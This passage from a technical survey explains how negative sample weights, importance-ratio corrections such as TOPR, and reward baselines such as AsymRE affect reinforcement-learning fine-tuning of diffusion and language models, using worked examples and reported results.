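Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, did test it separately. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a policy gradient loss and changed how it estimated the likelihood. The reward was GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects, on which the model started at 0.24. Without guidance, the results were:

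| Likelihood estimate | Sampler | Final GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual denoising steps | Random | 0.92 |
| Denoising loss | Random | 0.90 |
| Denoising loss | Deterministic | 0.96 |

With the same random sampler, the two estimates reached similar scores. The denoising loss also allows a deterministic sampler, which the step-by-step method can't use because its Gaussians would have zero width. The deterministic sampler makes usable images in about 10 steps instead of 40, and training with it was about 4.7 times as fast as training with an earlier step-by-step method.

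Choi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quality of the likelihood estimate, but another of their experiments makes that explanation less convincing. They tried three ways of weighting the noise levels in the denoising loss, and only the one that makes the loss a bound on the likelihood failed to train stably. The other two follow the likelihood less closely, so their advantage probably came from sampling that takes less compute and from steadier gradients.

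The loose bound alone therefore doesn't explain RWR's deficit, at least on this newer model. However, *GDSD* (2026) warns that the same kind of substitute can introduce enough bias to make training collapse in diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words.

### Varying the weights and the steps

The evidence on non-negative weights is mixed. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) compares a policy gradient with several other update rules, all using the same number of images per group. The policy gradient beat both fine-tuning on the best image in each group and RWR with exponential weights. Neither of these alternatives uses negative weights, yet fine-tuning on the best image improved the model over time, while RWR did not. So non-negative weights don't always prevent progress, and favouring the best images more strongly may help. The online versions of these alternatives refreshed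 their sampling model only every 40 steps, so the comparison with the policy gradient doesn't completely isolate the effect of the update rule.

In other experiments, training failed without negative weights. In *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which trains on the denoising loss with fresh samples, rewards collapsed almost immediately when the part of the loss that uses poor images was removed. *MeanFlowAdvantage* (2026) reports that two runs using only positive weights failed a collapse check and were stopped at step 300.

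One reason may be that the cause Black and colleagues name interacts with the sign of the weights. We can split positive weights into their average and the deviations from it. The average part is plain training on the model's own images. Its expected gradient is zero with an exact likelihood and fresh samples, as the first section showed for baselines, but generally not with the denoising loss. With that loss, the average part can pull the model toward flaws in its own images, such as those guidance introduces, and the pull matters more when the weights are nearly equal. Signed weights that average zero remove this part at the start of each round.

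The size of the steps also matters. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, trained a model to predict the difference in reward between two images from the probabilities of their denoising paths. For paths a and b with the same prompt, the training target is

log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/β,

where q is the original model. This is a regression, but it uses the same exact step probabilities as DDPO. Without a limit on how far each batch could move the model, the images soon turned into noise.

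With the limit, the method slightly outscored DDPO on 45 animal prompts. Its score on HPSv2, a model of human preferences, rose from 0.286 to 0.347, while DDPO reached 0.340. Exact step probabilities and relative rewards can therefore work without a policy gradient. Deng and colleagues also found that fresh samples gave significantly better images than a fixed set.

But fresher samples are not always better. *DiffusionNFT* draws its images from a copy of the model that can follow the trained model quickly or slowly. When the copy matched the latest model after every round, rewards rose quickly at first but training became unstable. A copy that followed slowly kept training stable but delayed progress. The best results came from a copy that followed quickly at first and more slowly later.

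DDPO's lead over RWR also comes from a narrow range of tasks. When Deng and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO became unstable and failed, while their regression method kept improving. Their schedule drew only 64,000 prompts, so most appeared once or never, and a running average for each prompt would have been based on little data. In *DLPO*'s speech experiments, neither RWR nor DDPO improved the model, because neither kept it close enough to the original. Policy gradient methods that penalised drift from the original did improve it.

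## Wrong answers as negative weights on a fixed dataset

Negative weights helped in several of the image experiments, where the model kept generating new samples. On a fixed dataset they can ruin the model, because training can lower the log-probability of a bad sample without limit. Leaving out the bad samples prevents this, but then the model learns nothing from them. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) propose TOPR, a weighting rule that keeps the bad samples but limits how strongly training lowers their probability. They used it to train Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on its own solutions to mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

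### An objective with no maximum

Suppose we lower every reward in the running example by 1, so that A, B and C earn −1, 0 and 2. The sampling probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward-weighted log-likelihood becomes

L = −0.6 log p(A) + 0.2 log p(C).

The second term can never exceed zero, but the first grows without limit as the probability of A approaches zero.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Expected reward | L |
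|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.15 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| 10⁻⁶, 0.999, 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.91 |
| 10⁻¹², 0.999, 0.001 | 0.002 | 15.20 |

The model in the second row nearly always produces the best output, yet L is much higher for the models in the last two rows, which almost never produce it. L more than doubles between those two rows, while the expected reward doesn't change.

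The gradient of L with respect to A's number, z(A), is −0.6 + 0.4 p(A). As p(A) approaches zero, the gradient approaches −0.6, so training keeps pushing z(A) down at full strength. This does no harm if the model consists of only three separate numbers, one for each answer. C gains on B throughout training, and the model ends up producing only C. In a real network, the same parameters produce every output, so pushing one answer down indefinitely eventually damages the others too.

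On-policy training avoids this problem because the model stops producing the bad output. At p(A) = 0.001, a batch of ten samples from the model has about a 1% chance of containing A, while a batch of ten from the fixed dataset still contains six A's on average. A contributes −p(A) to the expected reward, which can't rise above zero.

Training can still fail with fresh samples, however. In the experiments that *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, training without importance ratios or clipping collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, although other researchers had reported success with the same kind of objective. GRPO with entirely fresh samples and a weak KL penalty also failed, with its reward falling to zero around step 900.

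### Where the probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one output, the total probability of the others must rise. Penalizing an output raises every other output's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and we penalise a single sample of A. The gradient with respect to the logits is −0.9 for A, +0.8 for B and +0.1 for C. After normalisation, A loses 0.146 of probability per unit of learning rate, C loses 0.046 and B gains 0.192. C becomes less likely even though it was not penalised. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the same effect in a small simulated problem, where penalising one action tended to raise the probability of the most likely action and lower the rest, including a correct one.

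B would gain just as much probability if it were garbled text from outside the dataset. Raising the correct answers in the same batch pushes every unsampled output down. Le Roux and colleagues show that the two effects partly cancel, so a batch with both correct and wrong answers changes the sampled answers more and the unsampled ones less. In the running example, the weights add up to −0.4, so the net push on any output outside the dataset is upward.

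### Limiting the weight of each sample

Most remedies multiply a sample's update by a factor that depends on its importance ratio, p(x)/q(x). The table shows this factor for a bad sample that has become a tenth as likely, a good sample that has become five times as likely, and a good sample that has become a tenth as likely. PPO's clipping range here is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Method | Bad sample, ratio 0.1 | Good sample, ratio 5 | Good sample, ratio 0.1 | Does the objective have an upper limit? |
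|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE on fixed data | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Full importance ratio | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Ratio truncated at 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| PPO clipping | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| TOPR | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

STaR and similar methods filter out wrong answers and train only on the correct ones. The objective has a maximum because every weight is positive, and the gradient estimate has little noise because no sample gets an unusually large factor. However, this wastes all the computation used to generate wrong answers, which matters most on hard problems, where nearly all answers are wrong.

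**Full importance ratios** discard nothing and estimate the true expected reward, which can't exceed the best available reward. But the estimate is noisy, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the answer's ratio is about 17,000. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that practitioners usually weight each token by its own ratio instead. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that this biases the gradient, and that a few tokens with very large ratios can still dominate it.

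Truncating the ratio at 1 removes the extreme weights but introduces some bias. A good answer that has become improbable still gets a very small weight, just when its probability most needs to be raised. The policy gradient has the same weakness with rare good outputs.

With clipping, PPO ignores a good sample once its ratio exceeds 1.2 and a bad one once its ratio falls below 0.8. This bounds the objective and usually keeps the noise low, although a bad sample that becomes more likely keeps its full ratio. On a fixed dataset, PPO discards more and more samples as the model changes. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping also can't prevent a large first step, because every ratio is one when training on the batch begins.

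**TOPR.** This rule treats good and bad samples differently. Good samples always get a factor of 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so a good answer can recover from a low probability. Bad samples get the truncated ratio, so the push against them fades as they disappear. In the running example, as long as p(A) is at most 0.6, TOPR maximises

0.2 log p(C) − p(A),

apart from a constant. Neither term can exceed zero, and the maximum is a model that always produces C.

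Le Roux and colleagues prove that the factor for bad samples must be able to fall to zero. If it could fall only to 0.01, the objective would still contain −0.006 log p(A), which grows without limit as p(A) approaches zero. They also argue that a KL penalty or a baseline can stabilise plain REINFORCE only by partly or fully ignoring the wrong answers.

TOPR does not exactly optimise expected reward. The original rewards of 0, 1 and 3 are all non-negative, so with them TOPR is the same as reward-weighted likelihood training and stops at (0, 0.5, 0.5).

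Ritter and colleagues avoid these factors by giving every answer a finite target. Their method, OAPL, uses a squared error to fit β log(p(x)/q(x)) to the reward minus an estimate of β log Z. In the running example with β = 1, A's target probability is about 0.18, and the loss increases if training pushes A's probability below that. OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance ratios on three mathematics competitions. On programming problems, it learned from samples up to about 400 updates old and matched a publicly available GRPO-trained model while using about a third as many generated answers.

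### Llama trained on its own mistakes

Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 school-level training problems in GSM8K and 32 to each of the 7,500 competition problems in MATH. In the first experiments, they trained for one pass over this fixed set of solutions, without a baseline or a KL penalty.

On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but accuracy collapsed as it diverged from the model that had written the solutions. By the end, most of its outputs were invalid because they lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grading program looked for. Invalid solutions in the dataset also had a reward of −1, so training presumably shifted probability to invalid texts that the dataset didn't contain.

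PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did better but remained well below TOPR. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the share of invalid solutions.

Training on the correct answers alone was stable but gave much lower accuracy than training on all the answers with TOPR. The wrong answers helped most on problems that the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the accuracy of the original model. Removing the wrong answers from GSM8K also shrank the dataset by about a third, which could explain part of the difference there. But in runs on datasets of equal size, accuracy was highest when wrong answers had most of the weight.

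The evidence for truncating the ratios is more mixed. With the default settings, full importance ratios performed as well as TOPR. Their gradients grew steadily during training, but a standard cap on the size of each update limited the damage. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened this cap and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, TOPR still improved the model, while full ratios harmed it. By the end, 31% of the full-ratio model's solutions failed, compared with 12% for the original model.

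Training with truncated ratios for both good and bad samples reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR, but it did worse when correct answers had little weight, because the model couldn't recover good answers whose probability had fallen. TOPR's asymmetry therefore seems to make training more robust, but doesn't necessarily raise the best score.

The last experiments alternated between sampling and training, with 50,000 solutions per round. The model learned faster with TOPR than with training on correct answers alone. Le Roux and colleagues then drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. This gave 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. Both runs used TOPR and wrong answers, so the gain came from the choice of solutions. On MATH, this selection helped less in the early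 rounds, when correct answers were scarce.

Le Roux and colleagues also used TOPR to train an 8B model to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of judgements that the grading program couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning the required format rather than from better mathematical judgement.

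### Harmful updates late in an answer

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates on a large set of generated answers before drawing new ones, whereas a typical GRPO run makes about four. Accuracy levelled off early with the usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2. With a band of 0 to 5, the model learned much faster at first but then collapsed.

Before each collapse, the model had made tokens from its low-scoring answers far less likely than they were when it generated them. Tian and colleagues tried removing the worst of these tokens, those whose probability had fallen below a small fraction of its original value, such as 0.0001, but training still collapsed. Removing the other tokens that followed them in the same answer prevented the collapse.

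The token-level ratios explain this. Suppose one token's ratio has fallen to 0.0001 and all the others are still 1. The later tokens keep their full weight, although the current model would almost never write the text that leads up to them. TOPR uses the ratio for the whole answer, which here is 0.0001, so it would give the entire answer almost no weight.

Tian and colleagues kept token-level ratios but dropped any low-scoring answer that contained such a token. With this rule and the wide band, training matched or exceeded the accuracy of standard GRPO on four of five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average. Old samples can thus stay useful for a long time if training drops these low-scoring answers.

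### Training on wrong answers alone

The experiments described so far train on both correct and wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained only on wrong answers, which the model generated during training. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one attempt and with 256 attempts per problem.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
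|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. Unlike training on correct answers alone, it also preserved the variety in answers that success over many attempts depends on. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem.

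Zhu and colleagues explain the result using the gradient for each token. If the model gives a sampled token probability π, a penalty on the expected reward lowers the token's logit z in proportion to π(1 − π). This reduction is small when the model is nearly certain of the token, which protects ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, and also when the token has become unlikely. With plain log-likelihood on a fixed dataset, the gradient lacks the factor π, so the reduction for a token with probability 0.001 is about a thousand times as large.

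The probability removed from wrong answers goes to alternatives that were already likely under the model, so the method depends on those alternatives being good. Zhu and colleagues tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before any such training. They found that performance declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding correct answers at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones prevented the decline.

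*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tries the same approach on three models and disputes that wrong answers are enough. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on only correct or only wrong answers raised the reward, but using both worked better. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone damaged its reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress when trained on wrong answers alone and eventually wrote irrelevant tokens and garbled text. When trained on correct answers alone, it learned to guess answers without reasoning step by step.

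Tang and colleagues still found wrong answers valuable, and got their best results on Qwen2.5-7B-Math by giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also weight wrong answers more heavily, but argue that a weak model needs correct answers to learn what it should do instead. Their method gives the largest positive weights to correct answers on problems the model rarely solves.

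Researchers also disagree about when to emphasise wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest training on them alone as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recommend the reverse order in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. In their experiments with 7B and 32B models on programming problems, extra weight on failures made the models learn quickly at first, but later their rewards fell and their answers became less varied.

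Decugis and colleagues traced this to how the network's parameters changed. Wrong programs differ from one another more than correct ones do, so much of the gradient information specific to individual programs cancels out, leaving a shared push against tokens that don't belong in code. In the 7B model, up to 90% of the total change was in the output layer, and most of that lay along a single direction. Their method therefore starts with equal weight on successes and failures and emphasises failures only after the variety of the model's outputs falls below a target.

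The two recommendations come from different tasks and models, and nobody has compared them directly. Single runs are also weak evidence here. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), two runs with identical settings both gave wrong answers most of the weight, but one remained relatively stable while the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

### Useful steps in wrong answers

A reward of −1 for a whole solution penalises its correct steps along with its mistakes. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers, taken from a public dataset of long reasoning texts. The model improved substantially and performed only 5 to 10% worse than one trained on the same number of correct solutions. Many of the incorrect solutions contained self-correction and alternative approaches worth imitating.

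Models appear to learn more from plausible mistakes than from obviously wrong answers, even though the obvious ones might seem safest to penalise. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that near-misses were much more effective than other wrong answers, and that during one critical phase of training, each additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this idea by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

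Correct answers in the same batch may explain why near-misses are useful despite their good steps. If a correct and a wrong solution share their first ten steps and have opposite weights, their gradients on those steps cancel, and only the steps where the solutions differ contribute to the update. Without the correct solution, training would also penalise the ten shared steps.

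## Shifting the reward baseline when the data are not the model's own

In the experiments on wrong answers, a wrong answer had a reward of −1, so its weight was negative. Adding 1 to every reward would have made that weight zero, and training would have ignored the answer. The zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary. For instance, a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. The zero point doesn't change the expected policy gradient on a model's own samples, but it can determine what the model learns from older samples. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) use this effect in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AsymRE, trains a model on answers from an older copy of itself and subtracts a baseline slightly below the average reward, which gives correct answers more weight and wrong answers less.

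### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose we add 10 to every reward in the running example, where A, B and C have sampling probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The products of probability and reward become 6, 3.3 and 1.3, so a complete reward-weighted fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.566, 0.311 and 0.123. Measured with the original rewards, the expected reward is 0.68, compared with 2.0 without the shift and 0.6 before training. The shift makes the weights more equal, as the constant γ did in the Stable Diffusion comparison.

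With exponential weights, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the normalised distribution. At β = 1, adding 10 to every reward multiplies every weight by e^10, and normalising removes that factor. Changing the scale of the rewards does change the distribution, though it would not with linear weights.

| Weight | Fitted probabilities for A, B, C | Expected original reward |
|---|---|---|
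| r | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| r + 10 | 0.566, 0.311, 0.123 | 0.68 |
| 2r | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| exp(r) | 0.175, 0.238, 0.587 | 2.0 |
| exp(r + 10) | 0.175, 0.238, 0.587 | 2.0 |
| exp(2r) | 0.014, 0.051, 0.935 | 2.86 |

With many prompts, the factor cancels only if the trainer normalises the weights separately for each prompt. If a reward model scores every answer to one prompt 2 points higher than the answers to another, unnormalised exponential weights give the first prompt about seven times as much influence.

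### A pull, a push and a KL term

Le Roux and colleagues prove a general result about what a baseline does on a fixed dataset. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward gives the objective

L = Σ q(x) (r(x) − b) log p(x),

so adding 10 to the rewards is the same as setting b to −10. We can split this sum into the samples with positive rewards, the samples with negative rewards, and the baseline. For any fixed distribution t, Σ t(x) log p(x) equals −KL(t ‖ p) plus a constant, so each part becomes a KL divergence.

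Let R⁺ be the sum of q(x) r(x) over the outputs with positive rewards, and let q⁺ be the distribution that we get by dividing those products by R⁺. Define R⁻ and q⁻ in the same way for negative rewards, using their absolute values. The loss, which is −L, is then

constant + R⁺ KL(q⁺ ‖ p) − R⁻ KL(q⁻ ‖ p) − b KL(q ‖ p).

Minimising this loss pulls the model toward well-rewarded samples and pushes it away from badly rewarded ones. The last term acts on the whole dataset regardless of reward. It trains the model to imitate the data if the baseline b is negative and pushes the model away from the data if b is positive.

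In the running example with b = −10, R⁺ is 0.6, q⁺ is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and there are no negative rewards. The loss is therefore 0.6 KL(q⁺ ‖ p) + 10 KL(q ‖ p), apart from the constant. The p that minimises it is a mixture of 6% q⁺ and 94% q, which is the (0.566, 0.311, 0.123) found above.

When training starts from the model that produced the data, p equals q, so KL(q ‖ p) is at its minimum. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the baseline has no effect on the first step. The baseline's effect grows as the model moves away from the data, so a baseline that is harmless with fresh samples can become harmful with old ones.

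### From the lowest reward to the mean and beyond

For a model that stores one number z(x) per output, the gradient of L with respect to z(x) is

q(x)(r(x) − b) − (m − b) p(x),

where m is the average reward in the data. The first part stays the same throughout training. As long as b is below m, the second part holds back outputs that have become likely, and training can settle with several outputs still in use. At b = m the second part vanishes, so every z(x) keeps moving in the same direction at the same speed. Above m it changes sign, and outputs that are already likely get an additional push upward.

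The next table shows where training ends in the running example, where m is 0.6, if it starts from the sampling distribution.

| Baseline | Final probabilities for A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.566, 0.311, 0.123 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 |

Raising the baseline helps in this example until the baseline is far too high. At b = 2, the probabilities of B and C both start to grow, but the reversed second part pushes B up more because B started with the larger probability, and B comes to dominate.

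A baseline equal to the mean isn't always this safe. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives an example with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and sampling probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.58, and using it as the baseline gives constant gradients of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second output has the largest gradient because it is six times as common in the data as the best one, so the model ends up always producing it, with a reward of 0.8.

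Arnal and colleagues prove the general pattern for models of this kind. If b is below m, training converges to

p(x) = max(q(x)(r(x) − b) − τ, 0) / (m − b),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. When b is no higher than the lowest reward, τ is zero and this is the ordinary reward-weighted fit. As b rises toward m, more outputs drop to zero. At b = m, only the output with the largest q(x)(r(x) − b) survives, unless several tie. Above m, the final policy depends on the starting one.

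The paper also studies repeated rounds of training, in which each fitted model produces the data for the next. If the baseline b is below the mean reward of the first dataset, an exact fit never lowers the expected reward. But the process reaches the best output only if b is also below a second threshold, which depends on the sampling distribution. In the example with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, this threshold is 0.4.

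| Baseline | Probabilities after one round | Expected reward after one round | Rounds until the best output passes one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.28, 0.61, 0.10 | 0.59 | 98 |
| 0 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.91, 0.09 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.4 to 0.58 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | Never |

Once the best output has disappeared, later rounds can't bring it back. A very low baseline avoids this but makes learning extremely slow.

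Arnal and colleagues tested these predictions on a bandit problem with 100 actions, in which each action earns an immediate reward. The actions' average rewards were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The sampling policy had a mean reward of 0.54 and was very uneven, with one action making up about a tenth of the samples and half of the actions together making up less than 1%. After one round, policies trained with higher baselines generally earned more, up to a point below 0.54, but none earned more than about 0.89, although the best action earned 0.999. When the baseline crossed 0.54, the final policy went from using many actions to using only one.

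Training then ran for 40 rounds of 500 steps each. With baselines below 0.54, the policy improved from round to round, though 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less. With baselines above the mean, the policy became stuck on one inferior action in the first round and never recovered.

### Llama and Qwen on older answers

A language model's average reward differs from question to question, so a single constant could be below the mean for an easy question and above it for a hard one. Arnal and colleagues therefore draw G answers to each question and use the average reward of that group, r̄, plus a fixed shift δV. The objective for one question is

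(1/G) Σ (r(x) − r̄ − δV) log p(x), summed over the G answers.

The critical value of δV is then zero for every question. The method has no importance ratios, clipping or KL penalty.

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH problems, with eight answers per question and a reward of 1 or −1 for each answer. The copy of the model that generated the answers was updated only every 250 training steps. Each step used 128 answers, so each version of that copy generated about 32,000.

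Raising δV from −0.5 toward −0.1 tended to increase accuracy on the training problems and, less strongly, on the test problems. At zero and above, accuracy on both collapsed, and it collapsed sooner at larger values. At zero, the collapse came near the end of the run, so a shorter experiment might have missed it. To check that this wasn't chance, Arnal and colleagues ran Llama seven times with δV = 0 and seven times with δV = −0.1. All seven runs at zero collapsed, while the small negative shift made training more stable. The results for Qwen followed the same pattern.

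The model's answers also lost variety faster with higher baselines. Arnal and colleagues see this as the language-model counterpart of the bandit policy settling on one action. A bandit policy can still earn a good reward that way, but a language model has to answer many different questions with the same parameters.

The bandit theory can't fully explain why training was stable with a shift of −0.1. Most wrong answers still have negative weights with that shift, so the objective still has no upper limit. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a baseline generally has to be as low as the smallest reward to guarantee stable training. Arnal and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge under a weaker condition, but the z(x) of an eliminated output can still fall forever. In their language-model runs, replacing the data every 250 steps probably helped limit this fall.

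The shift of −0.1 also shrinks the negative weights by a larger proportion on hard questions. If four of the eight answers are correct, the weight on each wrong answer goes from −1 to −0.9. If only one is correct, it goes from −0.25 to −0.15. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) describes AsymRE as closely related to scaling down all negative weights when rewards are binary, but a uniform scaling factor would shrink them by the same proportion on every question. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so the model learns to imitate them. An unshifted group mean would leave these answers out of the update.

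One way to avoid imitating bad answers is to multiply the updates for high-reward answers by a larger factor. *Group-Relative REINFORCE* shows that this also adds an imitation term, but one that favours the better answers. Suppose half the answers have reward 1 and half have reward 0, and we give the correct ones a factor of 3. The weighted average reward is then 0.75 instead of 0.5. The update equals one with the same weights and a baseline of 0.75, plus imitation with strength 0.25 in which correct answers count three times as much as wrong ones. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, this kind of weighting produced higher rewards than GRPO at a similar KL distance from the starting model.

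Papers write the baseline shift with different signs. Arnal and colleagues add δV to the mean, so a negative value lowers the baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE* lowers it by subtracting a positive number from the mean. Decugis and colleagues also add their shift, δ, to the mean, but give the recommended value as 0.01, which would raise the baseline slightly. Arnal and colleagues instead suggest about −0.1 and saw collapse at zero.

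### A higher baseline for TOPR

Le Roux and colleagues found a very different optimum when they varied the baseline in TOPR, the method that reduces the weight of wrong answers as they become less likely. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline b gives correct answers a weight of 1 − b and wrong answers a weight whose size is 1 + b. If a fraction s of the dataset is correct, the effective share of correct answers is

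s(1 − b) / (s(1 − b) + (1 − s)(1 + b)).

A baseline of −1 makes this share 100%, because wrong answers then have no weight. A baseline equal to the average reward, 2s − 1, makes it exactly 50% for any s. Baselines below the average, which kept AsymRE stable, therefore give shares above 50%.

Le Roux and colleagues used two sets of 50,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. For each set, they varied the baseline so that the effective share ranged from 1% to 100%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10 to 20% for both sets and dropped markedly above 50%. The best share was also about 10 to 20% on MATH. Reaching that range with the half-correct set requires a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the set's average reward of 0.

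The two sets of results are compatible if the right baseline depends on the update. In AsymRE, the push against a wrong answer doesn't weaken as the answer becomes unlikely, so the trainer has to limit it through the baseline. TOPR already weakens this push, so it can give wrong answers most of the weight and learn more from them. TOPR also trained for one pass on a fixed dataset, while AsymRE periodically got new answers.

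Le Roux and colleagues also found that choosing which solutions to include worked slightly but consistently better than using the baseline to reach the same effective share of correct solutions. A baseline can change the weight of correct solutions but can't add new ones to the dataset.

### Updates that leave the optimal policy alone

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, approach baselines from the other end. They ask which updates would be zero on average if the model had already reached the optimal policy. An update that fails this test moves even a perfect model away from the optimum. They consider updates of the form

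Σ q(x) ω(x) (R(x) − b) ∇log p(x),

where ω(x) is a weight such as an importance ratio, and R(x) is either the plain reward or the reward with a KL penalty. The baseline b may depend on the prompt and the current policy but not on the sampled answer.

They prove that, with the plain reward, ω must match the importance ratio of the complete answer at the optimum, up to a constant factor, except for answers whose reward equals the baseline. In the running example, suppose ω is 1 and b is 0. At the optimal policy, which always produces C, the gradient is +0.3 for B and −0.3 for C, so training moves away from that policy. Changing the baseline to the mean doesn't make the gradient zero either.

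The importance ratio solves this in theory but is very noisy for long answers. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) shows that the exact correction for each token is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to and including it. The paper's method replaces the product of the earlier tokens' ratios with the smallest of those ratios, which is biased but much less noisy.

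A KL penalty makes a different solution possible. The penalised reward of an output is

R(x) = r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

where p₀ is a reference model, usually the starting one. The optimal policy is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), as in the earlier sections. Substituting it into the formula gives R(x) = β log Z, which is the same for every output.

In the running example with β = 1 and the starting model as the reference, the optimal policy is (0.175, 0.238, 0.587). C has the highest reward but also the largest penalty, because its probability has risen almost sixfold. A has a reward of 0 but a negative penalty, because it has become less likely. All three penalised rewards equal 1.23.

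At the optimum, every answer to a prompt has the same penalised reward, so the average penalised reward in the data is the same whichever policy produced them. Using this average as the baseline therefore makes every advantage zero. The group mean estimates the average from several answers to the same prompt, so we don't need to compute Z. With a baseline of zero, every sample would have a weight of 1.23, and training would pull the model back toward the data.

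Cao and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the baseline must equal β log Z at the optimum unless ω is the full importance ratio. They also show that training with the group mean as the baseline is the same as minimising the variance of the penalised reward over the data. In the example, this variance is 0.84 at the start and zero at the optimum. OAPL, one of the methods for learning from old wrong answers, has the same target but estimates β log Z separately.

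The argument requires that an answer always leads to the same result. Text generation satisfies this, since adding a token to a text has only one outcome. A model that acts in an unpredictable environment may get different results from the same action. Its penalised rewards are then equal only on average, so the optimal policy generally isn't a stationary point of the update.

Some experiments also suggest that limiting how far the model moves matters more than importance ratios. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE* removed the ratios from a clipped method similar to GRPO, performance on GSM8K hardly changed, but removing the clipping made training collapse. Clipping isn't a KL penalty, so this result supports the general idea of limiting movement more than the specific theorem.

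### A lower baseline as pessimism

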